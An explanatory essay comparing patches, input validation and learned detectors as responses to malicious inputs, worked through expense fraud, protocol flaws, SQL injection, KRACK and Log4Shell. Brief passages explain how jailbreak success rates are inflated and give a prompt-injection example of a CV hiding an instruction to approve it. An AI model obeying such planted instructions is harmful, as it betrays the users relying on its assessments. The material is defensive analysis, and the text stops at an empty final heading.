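# Fixing the Rules, Checking the Input or Training a Detector: How to Respond to Newly Found Malicious Inputs

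## What are the three ways to respond to a newly found malicious input?

An adversarial input is one that someone chooses in order to make a system fail in a way that serves them. It may be text in a web form that a database runs as a command (SQL injection), a sentence on a web page that a language model follows as though its user had written it (prompt injection), or a picture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the narrower term "adversarial example" for an input that resembles an ordinary one but changes a model's prediction to the attacker's choice. A well-known case is an altered stop sign that a vision system reads as a speed limit sign.

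A defender can respond to a newly found malicious input in three ways. The first is a patch, which corrects the system itself. The second is input validation, a fixed test in front of the system that refuses inputs without the right form. The third is a learned detector, a statistical model that is trained on malicious and harmless examples and blocks inputs that look too much like the malicious ones. Many systems use all three, but they rest on different assumptions and fail in different ways.

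### What each response changes

X is the set of all inputs that could reach the system, and f is the function that turns each input x into an output or an action. Some inputs in X lead to harm when f processes them.

A patch replaces f with a new function f′ that handles the bad input correctly. The system still accepts all inputs and changes only how it handles them.

Validation leaves f unchanged and defines a subset V of X. The system passes inputs in V to f and rejects all others. Developers can define V with an allow-list, which accepts only the inputs it specifies, or a deny-list, which rejects only the inputs it specifies.

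A detector also leaves f unchanged. It computes a score s(x) for how suspicious the input x is, and blocks x when the score exceeds a threshold t.

Validation and detection are formally similar, since the inputs that score at or below t, like those in V, form a subset of X. They differ in how the defender knows what is in that subset. A person wrote V down and can reason about all its members, including inputs that nobody has sent yet. The detector's score is learned from data, so the defender can find its errors only by measuring them on samples.

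A patch needs a statement of what the program should do. Without one, nobody can tell whether the patched program f′ is right or merely different. *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) formalizes this by pairing a program with a condition for when a run has gone wrong, such as "the program wrote outside the memory it had reserved". An exploit is any input whose run meets the condition, so the exploits form a well-defined set. The paper assumes that somebody supplies the condition. That is a modest assumption for memory errors but a very large one for a model that labels photographs, because nobody can write down in terms of pixels what counts as a stop sign. According to NIST, widely used machine-learning algorithms also lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can offer, so most defences for them are used because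 they appear to work.

Validation needs a V that a program can test for and that contains nothing harmful. V should also contain nearly everything that honest users send, which is hard to achieve. Brumley and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a short program that copies a web address into a space with room for four characters. Any longer address overflows the space. A perfect filter would run the program's own code up to the copying step and then check the address's length. But that filter is itself a program, and for other targets it might never finish running. Filters that need less computation are less accurate. A formula without loops has to assume some maximum number of blank spaces before the address. A regular expression, the pattern notation common in real filters, cannot count, so it cannot verify a checksum. Brumley and colleagues conclude from a theorem of computability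 theory that no notation weaker than a full program can, in general, avoid both missing attacks and blocking harmless inputs. They chose to let some attacks through in order to block nothing harmless.

The detector depends on future attacks resembling past ones. Machine learning usually assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same source as its training examples, but an attacker can choose inputs that violate this assumption.

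### An expenses program

Suppose a company's expenses program pays any claim up to $100 without review and sends larger ones to a manager. An employee wants $900 that no manager would approve, files nine claims of $100, and gets all nine paid. The code followed its rule correctly, but the rule is wrong. It limits the size of each claim, when the company meant to limit how much one person can collect without review.

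A patch can apply the limit to each person instead of each claim. The new program keeps a running total of what each employee has received since a manager last reviewed their claims, and requires a review when the next payment would take the total over $100. The first of the nine claims still goes through, but the second goes to a manager. The patch catches every split by one person, even if the amounts are unequal or spread over six months, because the total is the same however it is divided. It also sends an honest employee with two $60 train tickets to review, and the company has to decide whether that is acceptable.

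The total only works if it does not reset too early. US banks face a similar problem with cash transactions, which they must report above $10,000. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for bank examiners, a bank must add up the cash that it knows one person has paid in or taken out during a business day, across all its branches. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights financial crime, points out that deposits of $9,900 on separate days escape this daily total. They are still illegal if the customer's purpose is to avoid the report. FFIEC's *Appendix G* defines this offence, called "structuring", to cover people acting alone or together, in any amounts, over any number of days. The law can take the customer's purpose into account, but a program has only amounts, names and dates to go on. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by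 lawmakers of both parties*, reported in July that members of Congress want the $10,000 limit raised, which would spare banks some reports but leave splitting as easy as before.

Employees can still get past the patch by colluding. If nine employees each file one $100 claim for the same thing, each stays within a separate limit. To stop them, the program would have to detect that the claims pay for the same thing, but the claim form doesn't include that information. The new program meets its specification, which is that nobody draws more than $100 unreviewed, but the specification was too narrow.

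For validation, a sensible V requires a positive amount and an invoice number that no earlier claim has used. The amount must be positive because a negative claim would lower the running total and make room for another split. But all nine original claims belong to V, because each has a positive amount within the limit and its own invoice number. A test that looked at one claim at a time could not reject them without also rejecting honest claims for $100. The company could instead test an employee's whole series of claims, but that would be the same running-total check, done before the program runs instead of inside it.

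A detector is appealing largely because it requires no rule about totals. The company's auditors label the splits they have found, along with a sample of honest claims, and training finds what distinguishes the two. If most past offenders filed equal amounts on one day, nine claims of $100 on a Tuesday will get a high score, while eleven unequal claims over ten weeks, also totaling $900, may get a low one. If the auditors' files include colleagues who split a bill among themselves, the detector may catch some collusion, which the running total cannot do. It will also flag an honest salesperson who returns from a trade fair with nine similar taxi receipts. FFIEC similarly warns bank staff that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday may or may not be structuring, and that the bank should look into the account's history before it decides.

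### One input, its variants, or the whole class

A fix may close only part of a hole. The smallest fix blocks one input. For example, the expenses program could refuse any set of nine $100 claims from one person on one day, but the employee would then file ten $90 claims.

A broader fix blocks variants, which are different inputs that exploit the same fault or a closely related one. For example, a limit of three claims a day stops the ten claims of $90 and many other splits. An employee can still claim the same $900 by filing three claims of $100 a day for three days.

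A fix closes a class of malicious inputs when no remaining input can exploit the fault. The running total does this for splits by one person, as the remark about sums above proves. Collusion belongs to a different class with a deeper root cause, which is that the program doesn't take into account what the money is for. Whether a fix "closes the class" therefore depends on which class is meant, and a defender can be right about one class while an attacker still exploits another.

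Brumley and colleagues attribute the difference between the narrow and the broad fix to what the defender studied. Earlier systems looked for patterns of bits that appeared in captured attacks and not in harmless traffic. Many of these patterns missed attacks that public tools had rewritten into other forms with the same effect. A filter derived from the fault itself matches every input that triggers the fault, except for the accuracy lost when it is written in a notation that takes less computation. Their prototype built such filters from a single captured attack and the compiled program, without the source code. A defender can also work out where such a filter is imprecise across all possible inputs, but can only count the errors of a pattern from past attacks on the available test cases.

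### Measuring a defence

The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold t raises both rates, or raises one and leaves the other unchanged. The proportion of alarms that are false also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 10,000 employees file claims in a month and ten of them are splitting theirs. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% will flag nine of the ten and about a hundred honest employees.

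The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It is easy to misread because researchers differ on what they count as one attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a language model to give help its safeguards should refuse. If each try independently works with probability p, at least one of K tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392, the result is 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival method. They had counted the best of 392 responses for their own method but only one response for the rival.

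Chouldechova and colleagues then tested 160 supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak. They gave each request fifty times to a version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best purpose-built jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, but that study used a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Some of the requests also may not be harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and it is hard to see what harm an answer would do.

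The judge, often another model, is a further source of error. If the true success rate is α, and the judge counts a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of the failures as successes, the measured rate will on average be TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, so a reader who saw only those rates would wrongly conclude that the second system was safer.

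### Permit by default or refuse by default

The choice between listing what is good and listing what is bad is much older than learned detectors. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that if a designer leaves something off a list of permitted cases, the system turns a legitimate user away and somebody soon notices, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden cases lets an intruder in, and normal use may never reveal the error. The same would be true of the expenses program. An honest claimant would complain if a supplier were missing from the approved list, but nobody would complain if a fraudulent supplier were missing from the banned list and got paid.

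All three responses face the same difficulty. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all misuse a "negative" requirement. To prove that a system meets it, designers must show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

Thirty years later Marcus Ranum, who had written a firewall product in the 1990s, made the same case in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005). He attacks "enumerating badness", or listing everything harmful in order to block it. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised some 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine, so a list of the legitimate programs was easier to maintain. For an online banking project, he persuaded a client to divert every web request that did not match a complete list of correctly structured addresses. He reports that the site "has withstood the test of time quite well", but this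 is his own account of one site he advised, with no comparison site that took the opposite approach.

A reply in the mailing-list thread *Hacking's American as Apple Cider* objected that a company with 1,000 users and 1,000 programs has a million combinations to approve and keep up to date, so permitting by default is the only approach that scales. Grouping staff by role would greatly reduce the number of combinations, but someone would still have to keep them up to date. The objection gets stronger as legitimate inputs become more varied, because it is much easier to list thirty permitted programs than every sentence a person might reasonably type to a chatbot.

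Ranum also rejects "penetrate and patch", the cycle of finding a hole, fixing it and looking for the next one. If it worked, he argues, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of two or three a month. He contrasts it with mail programs such as Postfix and Qmail, whose designers divided them into compartments with separate permissions and which had very few bugs. The browser example doesn't show that patching fails, because a program that gains new code every year also gains new faults, and bugs can keep appearing even if every patch closed its hole. The comparison with Postfix is better evidence, and it favours designing faults out over repairing them one at a time, but it doesn't help a defender who already has a faulty program in service. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) calls the practice essential.

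Refusing by default can be unsafe. Designers have long considered refusal the safe way to fail, but Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, questions whether that is enough once computers control cars and aircraft. A braking system that ignores a genuine command because the command failed a check has not failed safely. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one calls for careful review, which may find that the breach does not matter.

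## When can the failure be fixed in the rules?

The running total in the expenses program catches every split by one person, and simple arithmetic proves it. Few repairs to real systems have such a short proof. Some of the best examples of repairs that can be proved to work are in security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages that two computers use to confirm each other's identity or agree on a key. A protocol has few rules and a purpose that its designers can state exactly, so an analyst can sometimes check a repair against everything a specified attacker could do.

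### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. It is meant to assure two parties, Alice (A) and Bob (B), that each is really talking to the other. Each has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a secret key that they never share and need to decrypt those messages. For each run of the protocol, each also picks a nonce, a random number used only in that run.

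Four of the full protocol's seven messages only fetch public keys from a server, and the other three do the authentication. Na and Nb are Alice's and Bob's nonces, and {…}Kb means the sender encrypted the contents with Bob's public key.

1. A → B: {Na, A}Kb
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}Ka
3. A → B: {Nb}Kb

Alice sends Bob her nonce, Na, and her name. Bob decrypts the message and returns Na along with his own nonce, Nb. Alice concludes she is talking to Bob, because only he could have read Na. She then sends Nb back, and Bob concludes he is talking to Alice, because only she could have read his reply.

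Only Alice's conclusion is sound. Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that a third party could pose as Alice. Suppose Alice starts a legitimate session with Ivan, an ordinary user of the network. Ivan decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it with Bob's key, and sends it to Bob as though it came from Alice. Bob encrypts his reply for Alice, so Ivan can't read it. But Alice is waiting for a message of exactly this form from Ivan, so he forwards it to her. She decrypts it and sends Nb back to Ivan, encrypted with his key. Ivan passes Nb on to Bob, who now believes that Alice has opened a session with him. If Bob is a bank, Ivan can ask it in Alice's name to move £1,000 into his own account.

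Ivan broke no encryption, and Alice and Bob both followed the rules. The fault lies in the second message, which doesn't show who wrote it. Bob wrote it, but Alice took it for Ivan's. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the message, which makes it {B, Na, Nb}Ka. If Ivan forwards that, Alice finds Bob's name where she expects Ivan's and doesn't answer. The name has to go inside the encrypted part, because Ivan can change anything Bob sends unencrypted. Lowe noted that the repair follows a design principle from Martín Abadi and Needham himself, that a message should name any party whose identity matters to its meaning.

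### What the machine check proved

In 1995 Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. He had good reason to be cautious, because the flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years. Lowe also says that a proof of the original protocol, published in 1989 by Needham and two colleagues, was incorrect.

The following year, Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* used a model checker, a program that searches all the possible behaviours of a small system. Lowe described Alice, Bob and an intruder as formal processes. The intruder could overhear or intercept any message, decrypt whatever others had encrypted with his key, write new messages using nonces he had learned, and replay encrypted blocks that he couldn't read. Lowe required that Bob accept a session with Alice only if she had started one with him. The checker, FDR, then searched for a sequence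 of events that broke this requirement. It found the impersonation in the 1978 protocol but no attack on the repaired one.

That search covered one Alice and one Bob, who each ran the protocol once. A real network has many users, who run it many times and in both roles, and an intruder might combine what he learns from several runs. Lowe ruled this out by hand. Suppose an intruder fools Bob. To do so he must return Nb, which Bob has sent only in a block that Alice alone can decrypt. The intruder can only replay that block as the second message of another run. Alice must have started that run, since nobody else could open the block. But the block now contains Bob's name, so Alice answers only if she meant to talk to Bob, in which case Bob is right about her. Without the name, Alice could have been in a session with anyone, including the intruder, and the argument would fail at this step.

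An intruder might instead pose as Bob to fool Alice. Lowe proved that this attack would need at most one further run, with Bob, and the search had already covered that case. Several intruders working together can do no more than one intruder alone, because renaming them all to a single intruder gives an attack that one intruder could carry out.

Lowe proves that no attack exists on a network of any size if certain assumptions hold. He assumes that nobody can guess a key, that secret keys stay secret, and that honest users choose fresh nonces. He also assumes that an encrypted block from one step of the protocol can't pass for a block from another step, and that the intruder can't alter an encrypted block or cut it into usable pieces. He warns that this last assumption can fail with cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages, and that his proof doesn't apply there.

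Assumptions like these are normal in the field. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that analysts treat encryption as perfect because no protocol could be secure without good encryption, and because they are looking for attacks that bypass it. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later narrowed the gap between the model and real encryption for Lowe's protocol. They proved the protocol secure against active attackers when its programmers use standard encryption methods that have their own security proofs.

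### SQL injection and parameterised queries

Suppose a website looks up customers by surname. A careless program puts the visitor's text between quotation marks in a line of SQL, the language of database queries, and sends the line to the database. Only the punctuation separates the data from the command, so a quotation mark in the visitor's text can end the data early. The database then treats the rest of the text as part of the command. The apostrophe in a name like O'Brien may break the query by accident, and an attacker can use the same flaw to read or change the whole database.

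One remedy is escaping, which marks each dangerous character so that the database treats it as ordinary text. A user named O'Brien can then use the site. But whoever writes the escaping function has to think of every dangerous character and every way of encoding it.

The PostgreSQL database supplies functions for escaping text. In February 2025 the security company Rapid7 (2025) reported that attackers could still inject commands through text that these functions had escaped, if a program passed the result to PostgreSQL's interactive terminal. According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094*, the official notice of the flaw, the functions failed to neutralise quotation marks in text with an invalid character encoding. Escaping works only if the function that escapes the text and the program that reads the result divide it into characters in the same way, and badly encoded text can cause them to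 divide it differently. The repair, PostgreSQL's *Fix handling of invalidly encoded data in escaping functions*, changed six functions. They now report an error when they meet such text or, if they cannot report one, replace the bad bytes with a sequence that makes the database reject the query. The attack worked only in narrow circumstances, but every supported version of PostgreSQL had the flaw, and developers who had followed the manual were exposed to it.

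A parameterised query removes the need to find dangerous characters. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the program sends the surname to the database separately. The database works out the command's structure from the developer's text alone, so nothing a visitor types can change that structure. David C describes this as solving the problem at its root in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

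Getting there still took a decade of breaches, because a sound rule protects only the queries that use it. OWASP's *C3* (2018), a guide from a software security non-profit, points out that some parts of a query can't take a placeholder. These parts vary by database, but the name of the column to sort by is a common example. For a column name, the developer has to go back to escaping or, more safely, accept only names from a fixed list. Placeholders also protect only the structure of the command. If a shop shows an order to anyone who types its number, a parameterised query will still fetch a stranger's order.

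### Conditions for a complete fix

Lowe's repair and the parameterised query both fixed a fault that somebody could locate. The first added a name that was missing from a message, and the second separated commands from data that had been mixed in a single string. In both cases, somebody could also state the intended behaviour without referring to any particular attack. Bob should accept a session with Alice only if she started one with him, and a visitor's text should never alter the structure of a command.

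The new rule must also cover every input in the class. Both repairs do, because neither depends on telling malicious inputs from harmless ones. Alice checks the name in every reply, and the database treats every surname as data. Escaping doesn't meet this requirement, because it handles only what its author listed as dangerous.

Finally, somebody has to be able to show, by testing or proof, that the change works. Testing would not have been enough in either case, because there are too many possible surnames and sequences of messages to try. Lowe needed a proof to extend his result from one small system to all larger ones. The case for parameterised queries is that the database never looks for commands in the value, so the value's contents don't matter. A defender who has only run a repaired program against known attacks has much weaker evidence that the repair is complete, even if it is.

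The statement of the intended behaviour is the hardest of these conditions to check. A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification includes everything the users need. In 2017, the KRACK attack made Wi-Fi devices reinstall encryption keys that were already in use, although the WPA2 handshake it exploited had been proven secure. The attack was possible because the formal model used in the proof didn't specify when a device should install a key.

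### The Wi-Fi handshake

For more than a decade, most protected Wi-Fi networks relied on a protocol called WPA2. When a phone or laptop (the client) joins such a network, it and the access point exchange four messages. The first two carry nonces, random values that both sides combine with a secret they already share, such as one derived from the network's password, to compute a fresh session key. After the third message, the client installs the key (starts encrypting traffic with it), and the fourth message confirms this to the access point. The client numbers each packet it encrypts, and the encryption is safe only if no number repeats under the same key.

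Researchers proved this handshake secure in 2005, and WPA2's main encryption method had a proof too. But in 2017, Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, which summarises his work with Frank Piessens, showed that the two were not secure in combination. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point resends the third message if no confirmation arrives. Under the standard, a client that receives this message again reinstalls the key, which resets the packet number to its starting value. An attacker who blocks the confirmation can therefore make the client reuse packet numbers, and can then decrypt its traffic. With some of Wi-Fi's encryption methods, the attacker can also forge traffic.

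The researchers' 2005 proofs still held. The session key stayed secret, and no attacker could impersonate either side in the handshake. But their model left out when a client installs the key. The security of the encryption depended on packet numbers never repeating, and nobody had proved that the handshake would keep them from repeating. Vanhoef says on the website KRACK Attacks that he found the flaw while rereading OpenBSD code to put off finishing another paper. He noticed the line that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program ran it twice.

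The fault was in the standard, so following it made a device vulnerable. Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to the main attack because they rejected the repeated third message, which the standard required them to accept. They were still vulnerable to a related attack on the group key, which all clients of an access point share for broadcast messages.

The fault had now been located, and it was easy to say that a client should install each key only once. Patched devices could also still work with unpatched ones, since they sent the same messages at the same times as before. Writing a rule to prevent repeated installation was harder. The updated standard had the client compare each new key with the one currently installed and, if they matched, leave the packet number unchanged.

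Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, found a way around this for the group key. A client can receive a group key in an ordinary key update or in a message sent when it leaves a power-saving mode. An attacker could hold back the second kind of message until the client had installed newer keys through ordinary updates. When the old key arrived, it no longer matched the current one, so the client installed it again. The comparison would have been enough if a client could never go back to an earlier key, but the standard's writers had overlooked how these two ways of delivering keys interact.

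The practical damage was small because the attacker could only replay old broadcast messages, and the 2018 update to KRACK Attacks describes even that as difficult. Vanhoef and Piessens also found that most vendors had patched their products properly. However, a patched version of macOS still reused an old nonce when it renewed a session key, which could produce the same key again.

A client that stored every group key it had installed would be safe from this, but a network can issue any number of keys. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed that the client store only the latest key from each of the two sources and reject a new key that matches either. They also recommended that it delete the group key before going to sleep. They gave only an informal argument that these measures would work.

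Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built a model that included the parts missing from the 2005 proof. It covers repeated messages, key installation and sleep mode, and it lets the attacker exploit any packet number that repeats. When they removed the patches, the model reproduced the 2017 attacks. This is good evidence that the model is detailed enough, because any one of the 2005 proof's three simplifications of the protocol would have hidden those attacks.

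Cremers and colleagues then proved that two countermeasures are enough to keep the keys secret and to authenticate both sides. A client must not reset the packet number of a key that is installed, and it must delete the group key before it sleeps. The proof consists of about 70 smaller results, and a program called Tamarin proved nearly all of them without help in about two hours. For the session key, this fix is as complete as Lowe's, though it came 15 years after the first proof.

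Cremers and colleagues neither found a way to make a patched client reinstall a group key nor proved that there is none. Their proof also covers only the design of WPA2, so a device can still have faulty code. In one such fault, Kr00k, Wi-Fi chips kept transmitting data after a client had disconnected.

### Failures without a faulty rule

Some attacks on WPA2 still work after these fixes. An attacker who records a handshake can test guesses at the network's password without contacting the network again. Cremers and colleagues call this a fundamental property of the design. The attack works even when the handshake runs as specified, because the recording contains enough information to check a guess. The remedies are a password too hard to guess or a different protocol, such as WPA2's successor, WPA3, which is meant to prevent such guessing.

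Other attacks use a feature that honest users need. The 2017 attack exploited the resending of lost messages, which Wi-Fi needs because radio is unreliable. An access point that never resends the third message protects even unpatched clients from the main attack. When Vanhoef announced the attack, the developers of hostapd, a program that runs many access points, had written a change to stop this resending but were still working out how much less reliable it would make connections. Clients could be patched instead, so nobody had to give up resending permanently.

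Often there is no such alternative. An online shop lets customers redirect a parcel to a new address, which helps a customer who has just moved but also a thief who has the customer's password. If the two send identical requests, any new function f′ that decides on the request alone must treat them the same way. Changing the rule for that request would only move the harm from one group of customers to another. The shop can ask for further proof of identity, which gives the program more information. Otherwise, it can accept some theft or withdraw the feature.

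Prompt injection is even harder to fix. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a language model whether a CV meets a job's requirements, but the applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it. A database can keep commands and data apart because it processes them differently. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection the way they can rule out SQL injection. A strict separation would also take away something users want, since they ask these models to read emails and carry out the requests in them.

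## Why do attackers so often get around a patch?

The researchers Vanhoef and Piessens got past the first repair to the Wi-Fi standard within about a year and reported what they found. Criminals and spies look for similar gaps in ordinary software, and Google has counted how often they find one.

### Old flaws in new attacks

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch for it is public. In 2019, Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, began comparing zero-days caught in use with earlier flaws to see whether better patches would have prevented them. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* reports that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Some attackers needed to change only a line or two of code to get a working exploit.

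The share then rose. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants among the year's 18 zero-days as of 15 June 2022. For the whole year, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) lists 17 out of 41. Eight of those 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited in 2020 or 2021, so defenders had a real attack to study and still did not block its variants.

Google suggests that analysts may also have become better at recognising variants and catching attacks that use them, so the rise doesn't prove that patches got worse. The counts cover only detected and disclosed attacks, and some entries are doubtful. Stone doubts that attackers ever used a Firefox flaw, one of the six from 2020, because nobody could trigger it without shutting the program down.

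There is no comparable figure for later years. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of 2025, gives totals of 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, but not how many were variants. Individual cases show that the problem has continued. In November 2023 Microsoft patched a way around SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns users about suspicious files. Zero Day Initiative's *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024* calls that patch "quite narrow" and reports that a criminal group was exploiting a new way around SmartScreen by December.

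A larger case followed in July 2025, when Microsoft patched two flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing server, and attackers switched to variants that bypassed the patches. According to Rapid7, researchers confirmed more than 400 compromised servers between 17 and 21 July, within two weeks of the original patch. Computing's *Microsoft issues emergency patches for SharePoint zero-day vulnerabilities* quotes a notice in which Microsoft acknowledged that its July update had only "partially addressed" the flaws.

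### How patches fail

Many vendors block only the path that the sample exploit took. Google calls a patch complete if it is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch leaves no way to exploit the flaw, and a comprehensive one applies the fix everywhere the same mistake occurs.

That happened with a Windows flaw, CVE-2022-21882, and a Chrome flaw, CVE-2022-1096. In both cases, Stone found, developers had blocked the sequence of steps in an earlier exploit but left the root cause, and attackers reached it by another sequence. An expenses program makes the same mistake if it refuses nine claims of $100 but accepts ten of $90. Chrome's first fix for CVE-2022-1096 was also incomplete, so its developers had to issue another patch.

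Attackers got around a longer series of patches in Internet Explorer. The browser automatically reclaims memory that a web page no longer needs, but it failed to track certain variables and reclaimed their memory while the page was still using them. One group of attackers exploited this mistake four times in about two years, each time through an untracked variable, and could reuse the rest of their exploit. The demonstration exploit for the attack that Microsoft's September 2019 patch was meant to stop still worked after the patch. A second patch in November fixed that and a variant, but by January the group was using another variant.

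A patch can also contain a check that is slightly wrong. Apple patched a memory error in iOS by checking that a size was below a maximum, but didn't check that it was above a minimum. In 2014, the developers of FreeType, a library that draws fonts, added a check to reject oversized images. But the check ran after the program had cut the width and height from 32 bits to 16, so a huge image could look small enough to pass. Attackers exploited this in 2020 against iPhone, Android and Windows users. The developers then fixed it by running the same check earlier, on the original numbers.

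Later changes to the code can undo even a complete patch. In 2013 a researcher reported that WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, could discard a record of the browsing history while still using it. The developers fixed every path to the flaw, including some the report hadn't mentioned. They also added a test and explained the change in writing. Stone (2022) traces how other developers undid part of this work in 2016 while tidying the code. One set of changes touched 40 files and another 95, and Stone thinks no reviewer could have understood what each change meant for security. The 2013 test didn't detect this because it used a different path, which the original developers had also protected in another way. The flaw, now called CVE-2022-22620, stayed open for five years, until Apple learned that attackers were using it and fixed it again.

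A mathematical proof like Lowe's covers a fixed design, but WebKit's developers keep changing their program. A repair survives only if later developers know why it is there. A test for each path to the flaw would have helped more than the one test, which covered only the path in the report.

Finally, a good patch doesn't protect a device that hasn't received it. The chip designer ARM fixed a flaw in its graphics software in October 2022. Google found attackers exploiting it on Android phones in November, but Android's security update didn't include the fix until April 2023. For six months, attackers could read about the flaw while most users had no way to fix it.

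### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java developers use to record what their programs do, and thousands of other software packages contain it. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a contribution that let it fetch data from other computers through JNDI, a standard Java interface. Log4j also searched the text it was recording for special expressions, called lookups, and replaced them with their values. Together, these features let anyone who could get text into a log make the server download and run a program of their choice. Websites routinely log what visitors type, so on many sites any visitor could do this. The fault resembles SQL injection, since Log4j looked for commands in text that should only have been data.

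An engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, Log4j's developers worked on the fix in public view and posted a trial version on 6 December. Three days later, a Chinese security company published a partly hidden picture of a working exploit. The Board considers it reasonable to suppose that somebody had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but couldn't confirm this. The developers hurried out the official fix, version 2.15.0, on 10 December.

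This version turned off lookups in log messages by default and limited JNDI connections to the server's own machine, which amounts to an allow-list with one entry. *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*, the official record from Log4j's developer, the Apache Software Foundation, explains why that wasn't enough. Log4j still carried out lookups in its configuration, and some administrators had configured it to add a value supplied by visitors, such as a login name, to every log line. If that value contained a lookup, Log4j carried it out too. Attackers could also get around the limit on connections.

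The Apache Software Foundation first thought this remaining hole would only let an attacker crash the server. Researchers then used it to run their own code on several operating systems, and Apache raised its severity score from 3.7 to 9.0 out of 10.

Version 2.16.0, released on 13 December, removed lookups in log messages and disabled JNDI by default. The developers no longer tried to separate safe uses of the feature from dangerous ones. But visitors' text could still reach lookups through the configuration, and on 18 December the project disclosed that a lookup referring to itself could send Log4j into an endless loop and crash the program. Version 2.17.0 stopped this by expanding nested lookups only in text from the configuration itself. It also removed support for LDAP, the protocol that attackers had used to fetch their code. Version 2.17.1 fixed a flaw that attackers could exploit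 only if they had permission to edit the configuration file.

Of these releases, version 2.16.0 corrected an incomplete fix, while the next two repaired nearby faults that researchers found once many people were examining the code. Apache's records are inconsistent about which release completed the fix. The security page lists 2.16.0, but another Apache advisory lists 2.17.0 for current versions of Java.

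Apache also had to withdraw some of its early advice. It had told administrators who couldn't upgrade at once to use a setting to disable lookups in messages. But other code paths in Log4j ignored the setting, so these administrators had blocked only the best-known path.

### Filters during the Log4j emergency

Many organisations needed days or weeks to find every copy of Log4j they were running. Meanwhile, they relied on web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website and block those that match a rule. *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure*, by Graham-Cumming and Martinho, describes how these filters performed at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The first attempted attack came nine minutes after the flaw became public. At first, attackers used a few recognisable patterns, which simple rules blocked.

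Within days many attackers were disguising their requests. Filters could easily undo standard disguises, such as writing a character as a numeric code. Harder ones used Log4j's own lookups to assemble the telltale word from pieces, so that it appeared only when Log4j processed the text. To recognise every disguise, a filter would have to process lookups exactly as Log4j did, the difficulty Brumley and colleagues had described in 2006.

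Graham-Cumming and Martinho therefore advised filter makers to treat any text that opened a lookup as suspicious. Such a broad rule is much harder to evade, but it also catches harmless text that contains the same characters. In a later post, Cloudflare says it had to update its rules frequently as attackers found new ways past them. The OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set is a widely used set of free filter rules, and its maintainers' *Comprehensive View of the WAF Market From an Open Source Perspective* (2022) concludes that Log4j exposed shortcomings across the whole market for such filters.

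The filters still had some value because undisguised attacks remained common even after disguises spread. Cloudflare was blocking about 27,000 requests a minute on 12 December. But a web filter can't inspect text that reaches a log by another route, such as a file or an internal system, so Graham-Cumming and Martinho urged customers to patch even if they had filters.

The Review Board found less exploitation of Log4j than many experts had predicted, though it found no authoritative source of data on exploitation. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. One US government department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

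### React2Shell

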